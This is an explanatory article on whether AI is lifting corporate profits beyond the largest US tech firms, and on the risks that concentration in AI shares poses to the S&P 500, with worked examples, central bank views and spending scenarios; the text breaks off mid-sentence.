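Slok compares profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Tesla) with those at the other 493 or so companies in the index. Both measures are rising for the seven and flat for the rest, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that, by Slok's figures, the seven companies' margins had climbed from about 15 to 25 percent. His similar comparison in June, Apollo's *Still waiting for AI to trickle down* (2026), used 60-day averages of Bloomberg and Macrobond data and found that revenue per worker was falling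 at small companies.

In *The buyers of AI are still waiting for the payoff*, Slok (2026) looked at industries separately and found few gains hidden by the flat average. He reported that health-care margins had halved since 2015. Margins were stuck near 6 percent at sellers of everyday goods and near 8 percent at companies that sell things people can put off buying, such as cars. The few real improvements looked to him like an ordinary business recovery.

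If anything, the way Slok divides the index strengthens his result, because his 493 companies include Broadcom, Micron and other AI suppliers that have become much more profitable. If the group's average margin is still flat, margins at the other companies have probably slipped a little.

Still, his data can't show that the gain was "zero." Profit margins also depend on wages, interest rates and the cost of materials, and they might have fallen without AI. A real gain can also be too small to notice. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant. The assistant helped them resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour, so the same work would take 13 percent fewer hours. At a company where support staff make up 5 percent of costs, that would reduce total costs by about 0.65 percent and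 raise a 12 percent profit margin to 12.6 percent, before the company paid for the AI.

Competition can also force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose AI lets every insurer process a claim for $10 less. If one insurer uses the savings to lower its prices and attract customers, the others have to follow. Customers then pay less, and the insurers earn about what they did before. But an insurer that stopped using AI would have higher costs than its rivals, so they all have to keep paying for it.

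AI companies could therefore have lasting demand even if their customers' profits never rise. In June, Slok wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely" on the promise of higher margins at the other 493 companies. That is too strong, because customers may have to buy AI just to keep up with competitors, and AI companies also sell to consumers, governments and businesses outside the index.

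Slok's evidence on spending is more worrying for AI companies than his evidence on margins. He says mainstream companies see tokens as a cost rather than a source of growth and are already cutting back on them. Many do not need the newest models and will not pay for them, he says, while start-ups backed by venture capital keep spending more. If he is right, some of the demand for AI comes from companies that, like the AI labs, are spending investors' money.

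He also doubts that cheaper models would solve the problem. He compares AI to a powerful calculator and argues that businesses run on judgment, trust and accountability, which AI does not understand. This argument is weaker, because a tool does not need to understand trust to write software or process invoices, and companies pay people a great deal to do both. Unlike Slok, Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to raise productivity and profits across the economy.

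### Why are other companies' profits growing?

Profits can grow even with the flat margins Slok reports. A company that keeps 12 cents of every dollar of sales earns 8 percent more when its sales rise by 8 percent. Earnings in the rest of the index grew 19 percent in the three years to December 2025, and analysts expected faster growth in 2026.

In *A broader foundation for earnings growth* (June 2026), the US bank BNY forecast that S&P 500 earnings, excluding the companies that benefit most directly from AI capital spending, would grow 15 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2027. Both figures are above the index's average of about 10 percent a year since 2010. BNY forecast growth of about 70 percent and 34 percent for the excluded companies. It concluded that the strength in profits was no longer confined to that group.

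But BNY's "broader market" seems to include some of the biggest AI companies. BNY forecast that profits would grow 22 percent across the whole index, 15 percent in the broader market and 70 percent in the group it left out. Those figures are consistent only if the 70 percent group earned about 13 percent of the index's profits at the start. Cembalest's 42 companies earned about 34 percent. BNY therefore probably left chipmakers and other suppliers out of the broader market but included at least some of the hyperscalers, which pay for the data centres.

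Two other forecasts for 2026 show how much the results depend on which companies are excluded. NDTV's *AI Impact On Corporate Growth Seen As Limited Outside Big Tech* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that excludes the technology sector. J.P. Morgan's forecast excludes both AI spending and energy companies, whose profits were also rising.

| Forecast | Left out | Expected earnings growth of the rest, 2026 |
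|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Technology sector | 7.7% |
| J.P. Morgan | AI spending and energy | about 8% |
| BNY | Main beneficiaries of AI capital spending | 15% |

The Bloomberg forecast is the oldest, made when analysts expected the whole index to grow by only 14 percent. Even so, growth of about 8 percent is probably a better estimate than 15 percent for companies with little connection to AI. That is a respectable rate, but companies can grow that fast without a new technology.

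All 11 sectors of the index reported higher revenue for the second quarter of 2026, five of them by at least 10 percent, according to J.P. Morgan's summary in early August. By the end of that month, 86 percent of companies had reported higher earnings per share than analysts expected, according to Gupta and Roberts. The index's total earnings grew by almost 52 percent, but that figure is a less useful guide to the typical company because it includes the suppliers' huge increases and the one-time investment gains.

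Broad growth of this kind can come from spending on AI rather than from using it. For example, a hotel near a data-centre site earns more profit when electricians and construction workers fill its rooms. It may not use AI at all, and it loses the extra profit when the workers leave. If it had instead used AI to cut its booking costs, it could keep the savings after construction ended.

Cembalest thinks profits like the hotel's are widespread. He bases this on the Institute for Supply Management's monthly survey of US manufacturers. When the survey results improve, the share of S&P 500 companies with rising profit forecasts normally rises about six months later. Since the AI spending boom began, that share has risen more than would be expected from the survey results. He concludes that hyperscalers' money is reaching other sectors, and that profit growth depends heavily on their continued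 spending. The hyperscalers' capital spending and R&D rose from $460 billion in 2024 to $870 billion over the 12 months before his September report, and much of the extra $410 billion became other companies' revenue.

But the survey covers only manufacturing, so the gap could also come from strong demand for services, higher energy prices or tax cuts. The size of the hyperscalers' spending is better evidence for Cembalest's view than the gap is. Neither shows that companies have become more profitable by using AI.

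### What studies of companies have found

A study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90 percent said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, according to *The Token Economy*, a finance newsletter from PROMPTED.

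This may be because people hardly used AI. Average use in the survey was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what people got done in that time, their total output would rise by less than 4 percent. Executives may not notice a change that small. Their answers also cover the past three years, so they are little guide to what newer models can do. The survey is good evidence that AI had not transformed most firms, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

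Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used company accounts instead in an October 2026 analysis (in Nordqvist 2026, *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*). He found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at US public companies grew 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. Operating profit rose from roughly 16 percent of revenue in 2019 to roughly 18 percent in 2025.

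Slok found no improvement outside the seven giants. Pearce's findings may differ because his figures include those giants and his average profit margins give more weight to companies with more sales. His period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the change. Revenue per worker can also rise without anyone working more efficiently. For example, if a bank closes its call centre and pays another company to answer the phones, it has fewer employees and the same revenue.

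Other explanations fit the timing better. Smith (2026) wrote in *U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever*, a New York Times article from July, that US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has been growing at its fastest pace in at least two decades. Smith partly credits remote work, digital tools and a shortage of workers, and describes AI as a recent addition that is not yet the main cause. AI has had little visible effect on the job market either. In June, Yale Budget Lab researchers found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed, according to Fortune.

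None of this work tracks individual companies' profits before and after they adopted AI and compares those profits with those of similar companies that did not adopt it. Such a study would be far more convincing than comparing the Magnificent Seven with all other companies.

### How long did earlier technologies take?

Computers also took years to show up in economic data. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth sped up around 1995, 14 years after IBM introduced its personal computer, and stayed high for about a decade. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Slok had applied Solow's remark to AI.

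Electricity took longer still. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the big gains in American factories came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used electric motors. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

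Companies may have to reorganise in a similar way to get much out of AI. Until they do, they pay for software, training and mistakes without earning more, so profits can dip before they rise. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Slok said in February that AI might follow one, but added "Maybe not". Flat margins are consistent with both a J-curve and a technology that never pays off.

The history is only a loose guide to company profits, because it concerns output per hour and some of the gains went to customers and workers. AI could also spread faster than electric motors or PCs did, since companies can use it over the internet on computers they already own. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said in July that he had never seen a technology with as much potential to raise productivity, but that companies would need "a number of years" to build it into their work.

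A delay matters more to AI companies than it did to the owners of power stations, because AI companies' equipment wears out faster. If AI took as long as the personal computer to produce gains, they would arrive around 2036. By then, servers bought in 2026 and expected to last six years would have been obsolete for about four years.

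## Does this concentration make the stock market more fragile?

The S&P 500 has become more fragile, mainly because many of its largest companies depend on AI spending. AI companies make up about half of the index's value, so bad news about AI could lower many large share prices at once. For most of 2026, other shares usually rose when some AI shares fell, which limited the index's losses. But in November, a sell-off in AI-linked shares lowered the index by at least 10 percent.

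### Size, shared customers and high prices

Warnings about a concentrated market often mix up three risks: very large companies, companies with the same source of demand, and high share prices.

When a few companies are very large, trouble at one of them affects everyone who owns the index.

Companies of any size can depend on the same customers. Nvidia sells chips, Eaton sells electrical gear and Vistra sells electricity, but all three earn more when hyperscalers build data centres. Similarly, a jump in mortgage rates would hurt every company in an index of 500 equally small homebuilders.

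High prices are a separate problem, because a share can fall even when the company does well. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and investors pay $40 a share. A year later it earns $1.20 a share, but investors will now pay only $25 for each dollar of earnings. The share price falls 25 percent, to $30, even though profit grew 20 percent.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* concluded that AI companies' shared dependence on hyperscalers' spending, together with weak points in how these companies raise money, makes bad news more likely to cause a "large and correlated" drop in expected profits across many of them.

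### Correlation matters more than the number of companies

A made-up index, half AI companies and half other companies, shows why owning more companies does not reduce risk much if their prices move together. Volatility measures how much a price typically swings in a year. Correlation measures how closely two prices move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no connection) to 1 (always together).

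Each AI share has a volatility of 40 percent and a correlation of 0.5 with every other AI share. If the AI half contains n companies of equal size, its volatility is:

40% × √(0.5 + 0.5/n)

This gives 29.7 percent with ten companies and 28.6 percent with 40. It would stay above 28 percent even with thousands of companies, because diversification cannot cancel the movements that the shares have in common.

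The other half of the index has a volatility of 15 percent. The volatility of the whole index is:

√(a² + b² + 2 × a × b × r)

Here a and b are half of each group's volatility, because each group makes up half of the index, and r is the correlation between the groups. With 40 AI companies, a is 14.3 percent and b is 7.5 percent. If r is 0.5, the index's volatility is 19.2 percent.

| Correlation between the two halves | Index volatility with 10 AI companies | Index volatility with 40 AI companies |
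|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 0 | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| 0.9 | 21.8% | 21.3% |

Having 40 AI companies instead of ten lowers the index's volatility by only about half a percentage point. Raising the correlation between the halves from 0 to 0.9 increases volatility by about five percentage points.

The real correlation was very low in the autumn of 2026, and Bianco found in October that the six-month measure had turned slightly negative. The Japanese bank Nomura found that the S&P 500 moved by only 0.8 percent over the month to early October, while the average share in it moved by 8.9 percent, according to the Chinese news report *标普500的平静，全靠十只股票和一个AI信仰？* (财联社, 2026). That gap was among the largest 5 percent of the past 30 years. The index was calm because large gains and losses cancelled out.

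That kind of calm can end even if the companies in the index stay the same. In the table, a rise in correlation from −0.2 to 0.9 makes the index over 40 percent more volatile. Brian Garrett of Goldman Sachs pointed out that correlations had been this low only twice in the previous 25 years, in February 2007, before the global financial crisis, and in February 2018, just before a sudden jump in volatility. Two cases are too few for a forecast, and after February 2007 the S&P 500 kept rising until October.

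Investors did not seem worried. In early October, about five weeks before the correction, Nomura's Charlie McElligott found that the price of insurance against a fall in the index was among the lowest in years.

### Is 40 percent a lot?

The ten largest companies made up about 40 percent of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, compared with 17 percent in 2015. Cembalest noted that the top ten's share was also 17 percent in the mid-1990s, before the dot-com boom.

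Forty percent is low by world standards, though. Cembalest compared the ten largest companies' share of the market in more than 40 countries, and only Japan and India had a lower share than the United States. In many smaller countries, ten companies make up most of the market.

This comparison is reassuring about the size of the largest US companies, but not about their dependence on the same demand. Switzerland's largest companies include a food maker, two drug makers and a bank, whose shares have little reason to fall together. Most of the ten largest US companies build AI data centres or supply them. Swiss investors can also reduce their risk by buying foreign shares. That is harder for owners of US shares, because the S&P 500 makes up around half of the world's stock market value, according to the Bank of England. If AI companies are half of the S&P 500, they are about a quarter of the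 world market.

The Bank calculated that AI companies' share of the S&P 500 had doubled from about a quarter in 2022. It used the index's June 2026 members for both dates, so its figures include companies that joined the index after doing well, a weakness they share with Cembalest's.

### Are AI shares too expensive?

The forward price-earnings ratio, the usual measure of how expensive a share is, divides the share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Cembalest calculated in January that this ratio rose by only about 3 percent for the S&P 500 in 2025, while share prices rose 18 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from a rise of about 15 percent in expected profits.

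Expected profits in the S&P 500's technology sector also rose by more than share prices over a longer period, from January 2024 to early October 2026, according to a finding by Cembalest reported in Mon Guide Finance. By then, investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit than at the start.

AI shares are also cheaper than technology shares were in 2000. In January, Cembalest put technology valuations at roughly half their dot-com peak. The table shows later estimates for the Magnificent Seven from Morgan Stanley's Michael Wilson, as reported by Fortune (2026) in April, from NewEdge Wealth, and from the wealth manager Cresset. Cresset's Ablin (2026) also calculated the figure for 2000 in *Market Update 6/30/26*.

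| Group | Date | Price divided by expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven (Wilson) | April 2026 | 24 |
| Magnificent Seven (NewEdge Wealth) | 26 June 2026 | 22 |
| Magnificent Seven (Ablin) | 30 June 2026 | 27–31 |
| Seven largest companies at the dot-com peak (Ablin) | 2000 | 52–66 |

The two June estimates are only four days apart, so they probably differ because they average the seven companies differently or use different forecasts. Both are far below the figure for 2000. Wilson also noted that the Magnificent Seven traded at 22 times expected earnings, little more than makers of everyday goods, although analysts expected the seven companies' profits to grow more than three times as fast.

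This measure assumes the earnings forecasts are right. If the seven companies earned 30 percent less than analysts expected, investors who paid 22 times forecast earnings would have paid 31 times actual earnings. Chipmakers can look cheapest just before their profits fall. If a memory maker's shares cost $100 and it earns $10 a share during a shortage, the ratio is ten, which looks like a bargain. But if the shortage ends and earnings drop back to $2 a share, the buyer has paid 50 times earnings.

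The Bank of England also compared share prices with companies' average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, taking interest rates into account. By this measure, US shares in July were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble. Without 30 large AI stocks from JPMorgan's list, they were still about as expensive as at any time since 2007, so AI is not the only reason for high prices. Using a ten-year average makes companies whose profits have grown quickly look more expensive than they are, but the Bank found a similar result when it used profit forecasts for the next three years.

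Interest rates also make the comparison with 2000 less useful. At 22 times earnings, a company earns $4.50 a year for every $100 that its shares cost. In early October 2026, ten-year US government bonds paid about $5.30 on every $100, one of the highest rates since 2002. Shareholders accept less now because they expect profits to grow. AI shares are less overpriced than dot-com shares were, but their prices could still fall a long way if investors begin to doubt that growth.

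### How borrowed money makes falls larger

Leveraged funds can make price swings bigger. They promise investors two or three times the daily return of a share or index, so they must buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall.

For example, suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that promises twice the daily return of chip shares. The fund borrows, or uses contracts that work like borrowing, to hold $200 million of chip shares. If the shares fall 10 percent in a day, the holdings are worth $180 million. The investors bear the whole $20 million loss, which leaves them with $80 million in the fund. The fund should now hold twice that amount, $160 million, so it sells $20 million of shares near the end of the day. After a 10 percent rise, it would have to buy $20 million.

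US leveraged share funds held about $200 billion in mid-2026, according to the Bank of England, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary US share funds of the same type. If the leveraged funds all promised twice the daily return, a 1 percent fall in everything they owned would force them to sell about $4 billion of shares that day. That is small relative to the whole market. But leveraged funds have grown fastest in AI-related shares, where their sales matter more. Cembalest cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the market impact of leveraged chip funds had grown fivefold since early 2024.

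Hedge funds borrow too, mostly from large banks. The Bank of England found that this borrowing had grown by about 40 percent in a year to a record, and that the funds had put more of their money into a few sectors, such as semiconductors. When those shares fall, a bank may demand more collateral, and a fund may have to sell whatever it can, including government bonds. These forced sales make unrelated investments fall together, so diversification protects investors less in a downturn.

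Goldman Sachs was more hopeful in early October, arguing that US hedge funds that bet both for and against individual shares would have money to buy shares after a large fall. These funds' net exposure, which is the value of the shares they own minus the value of their bets against other shares, was close to its lowest in five years, according to Mon Guide Finance.

However, a fund with low net exposure can still borrow heavily. A fund with $100 million of its own money might own $200 million of chip shares and bet $180 million against software companies. Its net exposure is only $20 million, so it is fairly safe if the whole market falls. But if chip shares fall 10 percent and software shares rise 10 percent, it loses $38 million.

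### The sell-offs of 2026

Prices moved sharply several times in 2026, and each episode shows something about how AI shares affect the rest of the index.

In the first half of the year, investors turned from the companies that pay for AI to those that supply it. According to NewEdge Wealth, shares in the four hyperscalers and Oracle had fallen 9.5 percent for the year by 26 June, while five suppliers, including Micron, AMD and Intel, had gained an average of 356 percent. The suppliers contributed about four percentage points, or 55 percent, of the S&P 500's 7.5 percent return, and the hyperscalers subtracted almost two points.

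NewEdge Wealth attributed the weakness of the Magnificent Seven's shares in 2026 entirely to investors paying less for each dollar of earnings, because they disliked how much the companies were spending. The split between the hyperscalers' shares and their suppliers' shares helped keep the index stable, but it may not last. Suppliers' profits come from the hyperscalers' spending, and NewEdge Wealth asked how far the hyperscalers' shares could fall before their managers cut spending.

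In mid-June, stocks fell across the US market because of a report that a South Korean chipmaker was slowing production of AI memory, along with fears about cheap Chinese models. Ablin saw this "hair trigger" reaction as a sign that stock prices left little room for bad news.

A larger AI sell-off came in July. Alphabet reported better results than analysts expected, but its forecast for capital spending worried investors. Wellington Shields' brokerage commentary *Sell the S&P 500… Buy the S&P 500 Equal Weight* describes how investors moved money into health care, materials, retailers and homebuilders. At one point in the year, Nvidia had fallen 18 percent from its peak and Meta and Micron at least 25 percent, yet in late July the S&P 500 was less than 2.5 percent below its record.

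Some of the year's worst performers were also AI companies by Cembalest's definition. By mid-July, 30 stocks in the index had fallen more than 30 percent since January, including Oracle, Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Many investors fear that AI will replace some of the software these companies sell. News that helps chipmakers can therefore hurt software companies, so the 42 stocks don't always move together.

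From August the pattern reversed, and the largest companies held up the index while most other shares fell. On 25 September, nearly 60 percent of S&P 500 companies were more than 20 percent below their record highs, while the index was within 1 percent of its own, according to Mon Guide Finance. That share had rarely been higher in the about 435 observations since 1990 when the index was this close to a record.

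The gap seems to have narrowed by late October. On 21 October the median company in the index was about 15 percent below its peak, according to EconoTimes' *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak* (2026). That means fewer than half of companies were more than 20 percent down, compared with 60 percent earlier. Shares outside AI had risen in the meantime, although the two sources may also define a peak differently.

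A crash does not necessarily follow when most shares have already fallen. Wellington Shields called this a "rolling bear market", in which different groups of shares fall at different times, and saw the rotation as healthy. That argument holds as long as other shares rise when the largest companies fall. If AI companies make up half of the index, a 20 percent drop in their shares lowers the index by 10 percent unless other shares rise.

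In November, gains elsewhere were too small to prevent a correction. Cembalest had predicted in January that the market would fall 10 to 15 percent at some point in 2026, then recover and end the year up.

The summer sell-offs are only modest evidence of resilience. Investors also switched from technology to other shares in 2000, after the dot-com peak, and many older companies did well that summer. The S&P 500 still lost about half its value by October 2002.

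### What are central banks worried about?

Central banks have warned about AI and market concentration for more than a year. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Bank of England called share prices "stretched" and said that the growing concentration of stock indices left markets "particularly exposed" if expectations about AI changed. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, gave a similar warning on 1 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*.

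Anyone who sold after the October 2025 warning would have missed a large gain. The S&P 500 rose about 16 percent from the day of the warning to its record on 6 October 2026, and even a 10 percent fall from that record would have left it higher than when the warning was issued. But the Bank was describing how badly markets could react to a shock, without predicting when one would come.

By November 2026 the Bank of England was worried about debt as well as share prices. It still considered shares expensive on some measures, despite recent falls, and dependent on AI delivering the expected profits, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI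 lab that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. This makes it hard to tell how much the lab would buy without the investment.

The European Central Bank raised the same problem that month. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls expectations for AI companies' profits "very ambitious" and notes that circular financing hides how strong demand really is.

Ablin disagreed with comparisons to the telecoms bust, writing that the AI boom has nothing like the capacity trades that Global Crossing and other network operators made with one another and reported as revenue. He is right that the two differ, because AI labs use the computing power they buy and have many paying customers. But the labs need investors' money to pay for much of that computing power, so circular deals can still make demand look stronger than it is.

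The evidence from November is fairly reassuring about banks and other markets. The Bank of England found that borrowing and other weak points had amplified some price movements, but that trouble had rarely spread between markets. In July it had judged that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten the British financial system directly. It is more concerned about AI shares falling at the same time as trouble in government bonds or private lending.

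### Do concentrated markets do worse later?

Research gives some reason to expect lower returns after periods of high concentration, but it is little help in predicting when they will come. In October 2024, Goldman Sachs strategists led by David Kostin forecast that the S&P 500 would return 3 percent a year over the next decade. The forecast would have been 7 percent if their model had left out market concentration. They argued that very few companies sustain fast growth and high margins for many years, so an index that depends on a few leaders usually slows when those companies slow.

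Goldman's forecast of 3 percent a year looks too low so far. That return compounds to 34 percent over ten years, and the S&P 500 gained about 33 percent in the first two, not counting dividends. The forecast will be right only if returns are close to zero until 2034. In late 2025, other Goldman strategists forecast 6.5 percent a year.

The short history makes it difficult to do better. Only four complete, non-overlapping ten-year periods have passed since 1980, and interest rates, taxes and the kinds of company in the index changed between them.

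Research on individual companies is stronger because there are more cases. Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment firm, found that US companies typically beat the market by a wide margin before they joined the ten largest, and on average lagged it slightly over the next ten years. Dimensional has an interest in this result, since many of its funds hold more small companies than the index does. The result is also unsurprising, because a company has to grow exceptionally fast to reach the top ten and cannot keep growing that fast forever.

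The best-known example of high prices among large, admired companies is the Nifty Fifty of the early 1970s. Investors thought these shares were so good that they could buy them at any price and never sell. In December 1972 the shares cost about 42 times earnings, more than twice the ratio for the S&P 500. By October 1974 the index had lost almost half its value, and some of the fifty had fallen much further, including the camera maker Polaroid, which lost about 90 percent.

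Even so, the economist Jeremy Siegel found that someone who bought all fifty at the peak and held them for 25 years, until 1998, earned almost as much as the index. People who bought at those high prices and sold early took heavy losses.

The Nifty Fifty illustrate the risk of high share prices better than the risk of companies relying on the same customers. They included Coca-Cola, McDonald's, Disney and IBM, which had few customers in common. Inflation and an oil crisis also made their fall worse. Shares in today's AI leaders are cheaper, but the companies depend much more on one another.

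Nineteenth-century railways had more in common with AI, because they too needed huge investment before they earned much. Bianco compared his 41 AI companies, which made up 49 percent of the S&P 500, with the leading stocks in earlier booms. Only the railways had reached a higher percentage. But he adapted a Bank of America chart by replacing its group of current leaders with his broader one, so the periods may not all be measured the same way.

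Railways made up about 63 percent of the US stock market's value in 1900, according to the financial historians Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. This figure overstates how much they dominated the economy, because most factories, farms and shops were not listed on the stock exchange.

The railways' finances were also weaker than the hyperscalers'. The railways built with borrowed money, and by the mid-1890s companies that ran about a quarter of US track were bankrupt. In *AI-conscious asset allocation*, a guide for large investors, J.P. Morgan Asset Management argues that the strength of today's companies is a "double-edged sword", because their profits protect the boom from the failures that ended earlier ones but also allow them to overinvest for longer.

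Dimson and his colleagues found that railway stocks beat the US market over the century after 1900, even though railways now make up less than 1 percent of it. Their share of the market shrank largely because new industries emerged and grew. The AI companies' share of the index could likewise fall without a crash if other companies grew faster.

### What does an index fund own?

A $10,000 investment in an ordinary S&P 500 fund buys about $4,900 of AI shares, based on Bianco's figures, because the fund copies the index's weights. An equal-weighted fund invests equally in each of the 500 or so companies and rebalances every few months.

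| $10,000 in | Ten largest companies | 41 AI companies | Loss if AI shares fall 30% and others do not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary S&P 500 fund | $4,000 | $4,900 | $1,460 |
| Equal-weighted fund | $200 | $820 | $250 |

The equal-weighted fund reduces AI risk, but it owns much more of the index's smaller companies, trades more, and keeps selling its winners. Only about 30 percent of S&P 500 companies beat the index over the past three years, according to Mon Guide Finance, so a fund that held equal amounts of them all was likely to fall behind.

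The two funds took turns to lead in 2026:

| Period in 2026 | S&P 500 | Equal-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 26 June | +7.5% | +10.5% |
| 3 August to early October | +2.6% | −3% |

Wellington Shields advised readers to switch to the equal-weighted version in July, just before that version fell behind. The November sell-off may have helped those who followed the advice, but the example shows how hard such a switch is to time.

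Investors who spread their money more widely still own shares in AI companies. An emerging-market stock fund, for example, is likely to hold TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so it is partly a bet on the same data centres.

Corporate bonds add a smaller amount of exposure. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers' AI-related bonds to make up about 8 percent of the bonds issued in 2026 by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their share of a typical fund's bonds is probably lower, because most of those date from earlier years. Bondholders also lose much less than shareholders if a profitable company disappoints. Some of the new bonds are in euros, and the ECB considers them one way a fall in AI valuations could hurt European investors, Xinhua reported.

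An S&P 500 fund now protects its owners less against trouble in one industry than it did ten years ago. Owning a lot of AI stock isn't necessarily a mistake, though. It made index-fund holders a great deal of money over the past three years, and nobody knows which companies will lead next.

### J.P. Morgan's advice

*AI-conscious asset allocation*, written by the J.P. Morgan Asset Management group that Cembalest chairs, recommends choosing AI companies selectively instead of buying the whole market. It also recommends spreading AI investments across shares, private companies, loans and infrastructure, and holding more assets that depend less on AI, such as high-quality bonds and property. It argues that current market conditions "raise the risks for passive strategies", meaning index funds.

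J.P. Morgan Asset Management has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells actively managed funds, in which managers choose the investments. These funds usually charge more than index funds. On a $10,000 investment, a fund that charges 0.7 percent costs $70 a year, while an index fund that charges 0.05 percent costs $5. Private investments usually have even higher fees.

The group is right that index funds have become riskier, but this does not mean active managers will do better. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, regularly finds that about nine in ten active funds investing in large US companies trail the index over 15 years. It earns fees from index funds, so it also has a financial interest, but its comparison uses the funds' actual results. A manager who avoids the largest AI companies also takes a risk, since clients may leave if those shares keep rising.

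Spreading AI investments over more asset classes may reduce risk less than it seems. The guide notes that AI investments have so far tended to rise and fall together. A loan to a data-centre developer also depends on many of the same customers as Nvidia's shares do.

Moving some money into bonds is the simplest part of the advice, and investors can do it cheaply without an active manager. It worked poorly in 2026, when rising interest rates pushed bond prices down, which McElligott thinks kept bonds from offsetting falls in shares. Bonds could still help if bad news about AI slowed the economy and brought interest rates down.

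## What would happen if AI spending slowed?

If the hyperscalers stopped increasing their AI spending, S&P 500 profits would probably keep growing, but only about half as fast as Goldman Sachs expects for 2027. A deep cut in spending could eliminate profit growth and bring the US economy close to a recession. Share prices would probably fall by more than profits, because investors have paid for growth that would not come.

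In late 2026 spending was still rising. Goldman Sachs expects worldwide AI investment to grow from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Analysts have predicted slowdowns too early. Goldman reported that in late 2025 they expected growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending to drop from 75 percent to 25 percent by the end of 2026. Instead, the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend up to 80 percent more in 2026 than in 2025.

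### Slower growth, no growth and a fall

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about $328 billion more than in 2025. The table shows four scenarios for their spending in 2027.

| Path in 2027 | Spending | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same increase as in 2026 | $1,068 billion | +$328 billion |
| Half that increase | $904 billion | +$164 billion |
| No growth | $740 billion | 0 |
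| 30 percent fall | $518 billion | −$222 billion |

In the second row, suppliers would still have record sales, but those sales would grow by only half as many dollars as in 2026. In the third row, sales would stay at their 2026 level. Sales would fall only in the last row.

Economic growth also depends on how much spending rises each year, not on its level. A Goldman forecast reported in Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* puts AI investment at 0.9 percent of the world's economic output in 2026, 1.3 percent in 2027 and 1.4 percent in 2028. Investment would reach a record in 2028, but its share of output would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 the year before, so most of the boost to growth would disappear even if no company cut its budget.

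### Orders and suppliers' profits

Hyperscalers cannot stop spending quickly, because they have already promised to buy equipment and rent buildings for years ahead. A half-finished data centre is worth little without servers, so they would probably finish most current projects and cancel or delay later ones. Suppliers' new orders could fall several quarters before their sales did.

Companies further up the supply chain can lose business even if AI spending only levels off. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and replaces a tenth of them each year. Demand for its chips rises by half, so it orders 60 machines, ten as replacements and 50 to expand. The next year, demand stays at the new level. The chipmaker now has 150 machines and orders only 15 replacements, so its machine orders fall by 75 percent.

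Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make chipmaking equipment. All three are in the S&P 500 but not among Cembalest's 42 companies, so some of the damage from a slowdown would fall on the rest of the index.

Suppliers' profits also depend on prices, and memory prices could drop sharply if demand levelled off. Micron made a profit of almost $9 billion in its 2022 financial year and lost almost $6 billion the next year, when memory prices collapsed.

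In September 2026, Goldman estimated that lower chip prices could cut S&P 500 earnings by about 10 percent in a bad case, according to an AI-written summary on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Goldman's analysts expected chips to stay scarce until the end of 2027, which would make a price collapse before then less likely.

### What Goldman's December forecast implies

Ben Snider and his colleagues at Goldman forecast in December 2026 that AI spending would keep supporting profits, but by less each year. They expect S&P 500 earnings per share to grow by about 30 percent in 2026, 18 percent in 2027 and 11 percent in 2028, reaching $460 that year, according to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026). An index's earnings per share are its companies' combined profits, put on the same scale as the index level so investors can divide one by the other.

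The forecast excludes gains and losses on the large technology companies' stakes in other firms. Those gains explain much of the difference from Goldman's November figures, which showed growth of 36 percent in 2026 and only 11 percent in 2027. Large gains in 2026 make growth look higher that year and lower the next.

Goldman's forecast is about 8 percent below the $499 in earnings per share that other analysts expected for 2028. A shortfall of that size would be normal, since 东方财富网 reports that over the past 35 years earnings have typically come in 5 to 10 percent below what analysts expected two years earlier.

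Snider's team warned that a fall in AI spending, or in chipmakers' profit margins, would do more damage. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much:

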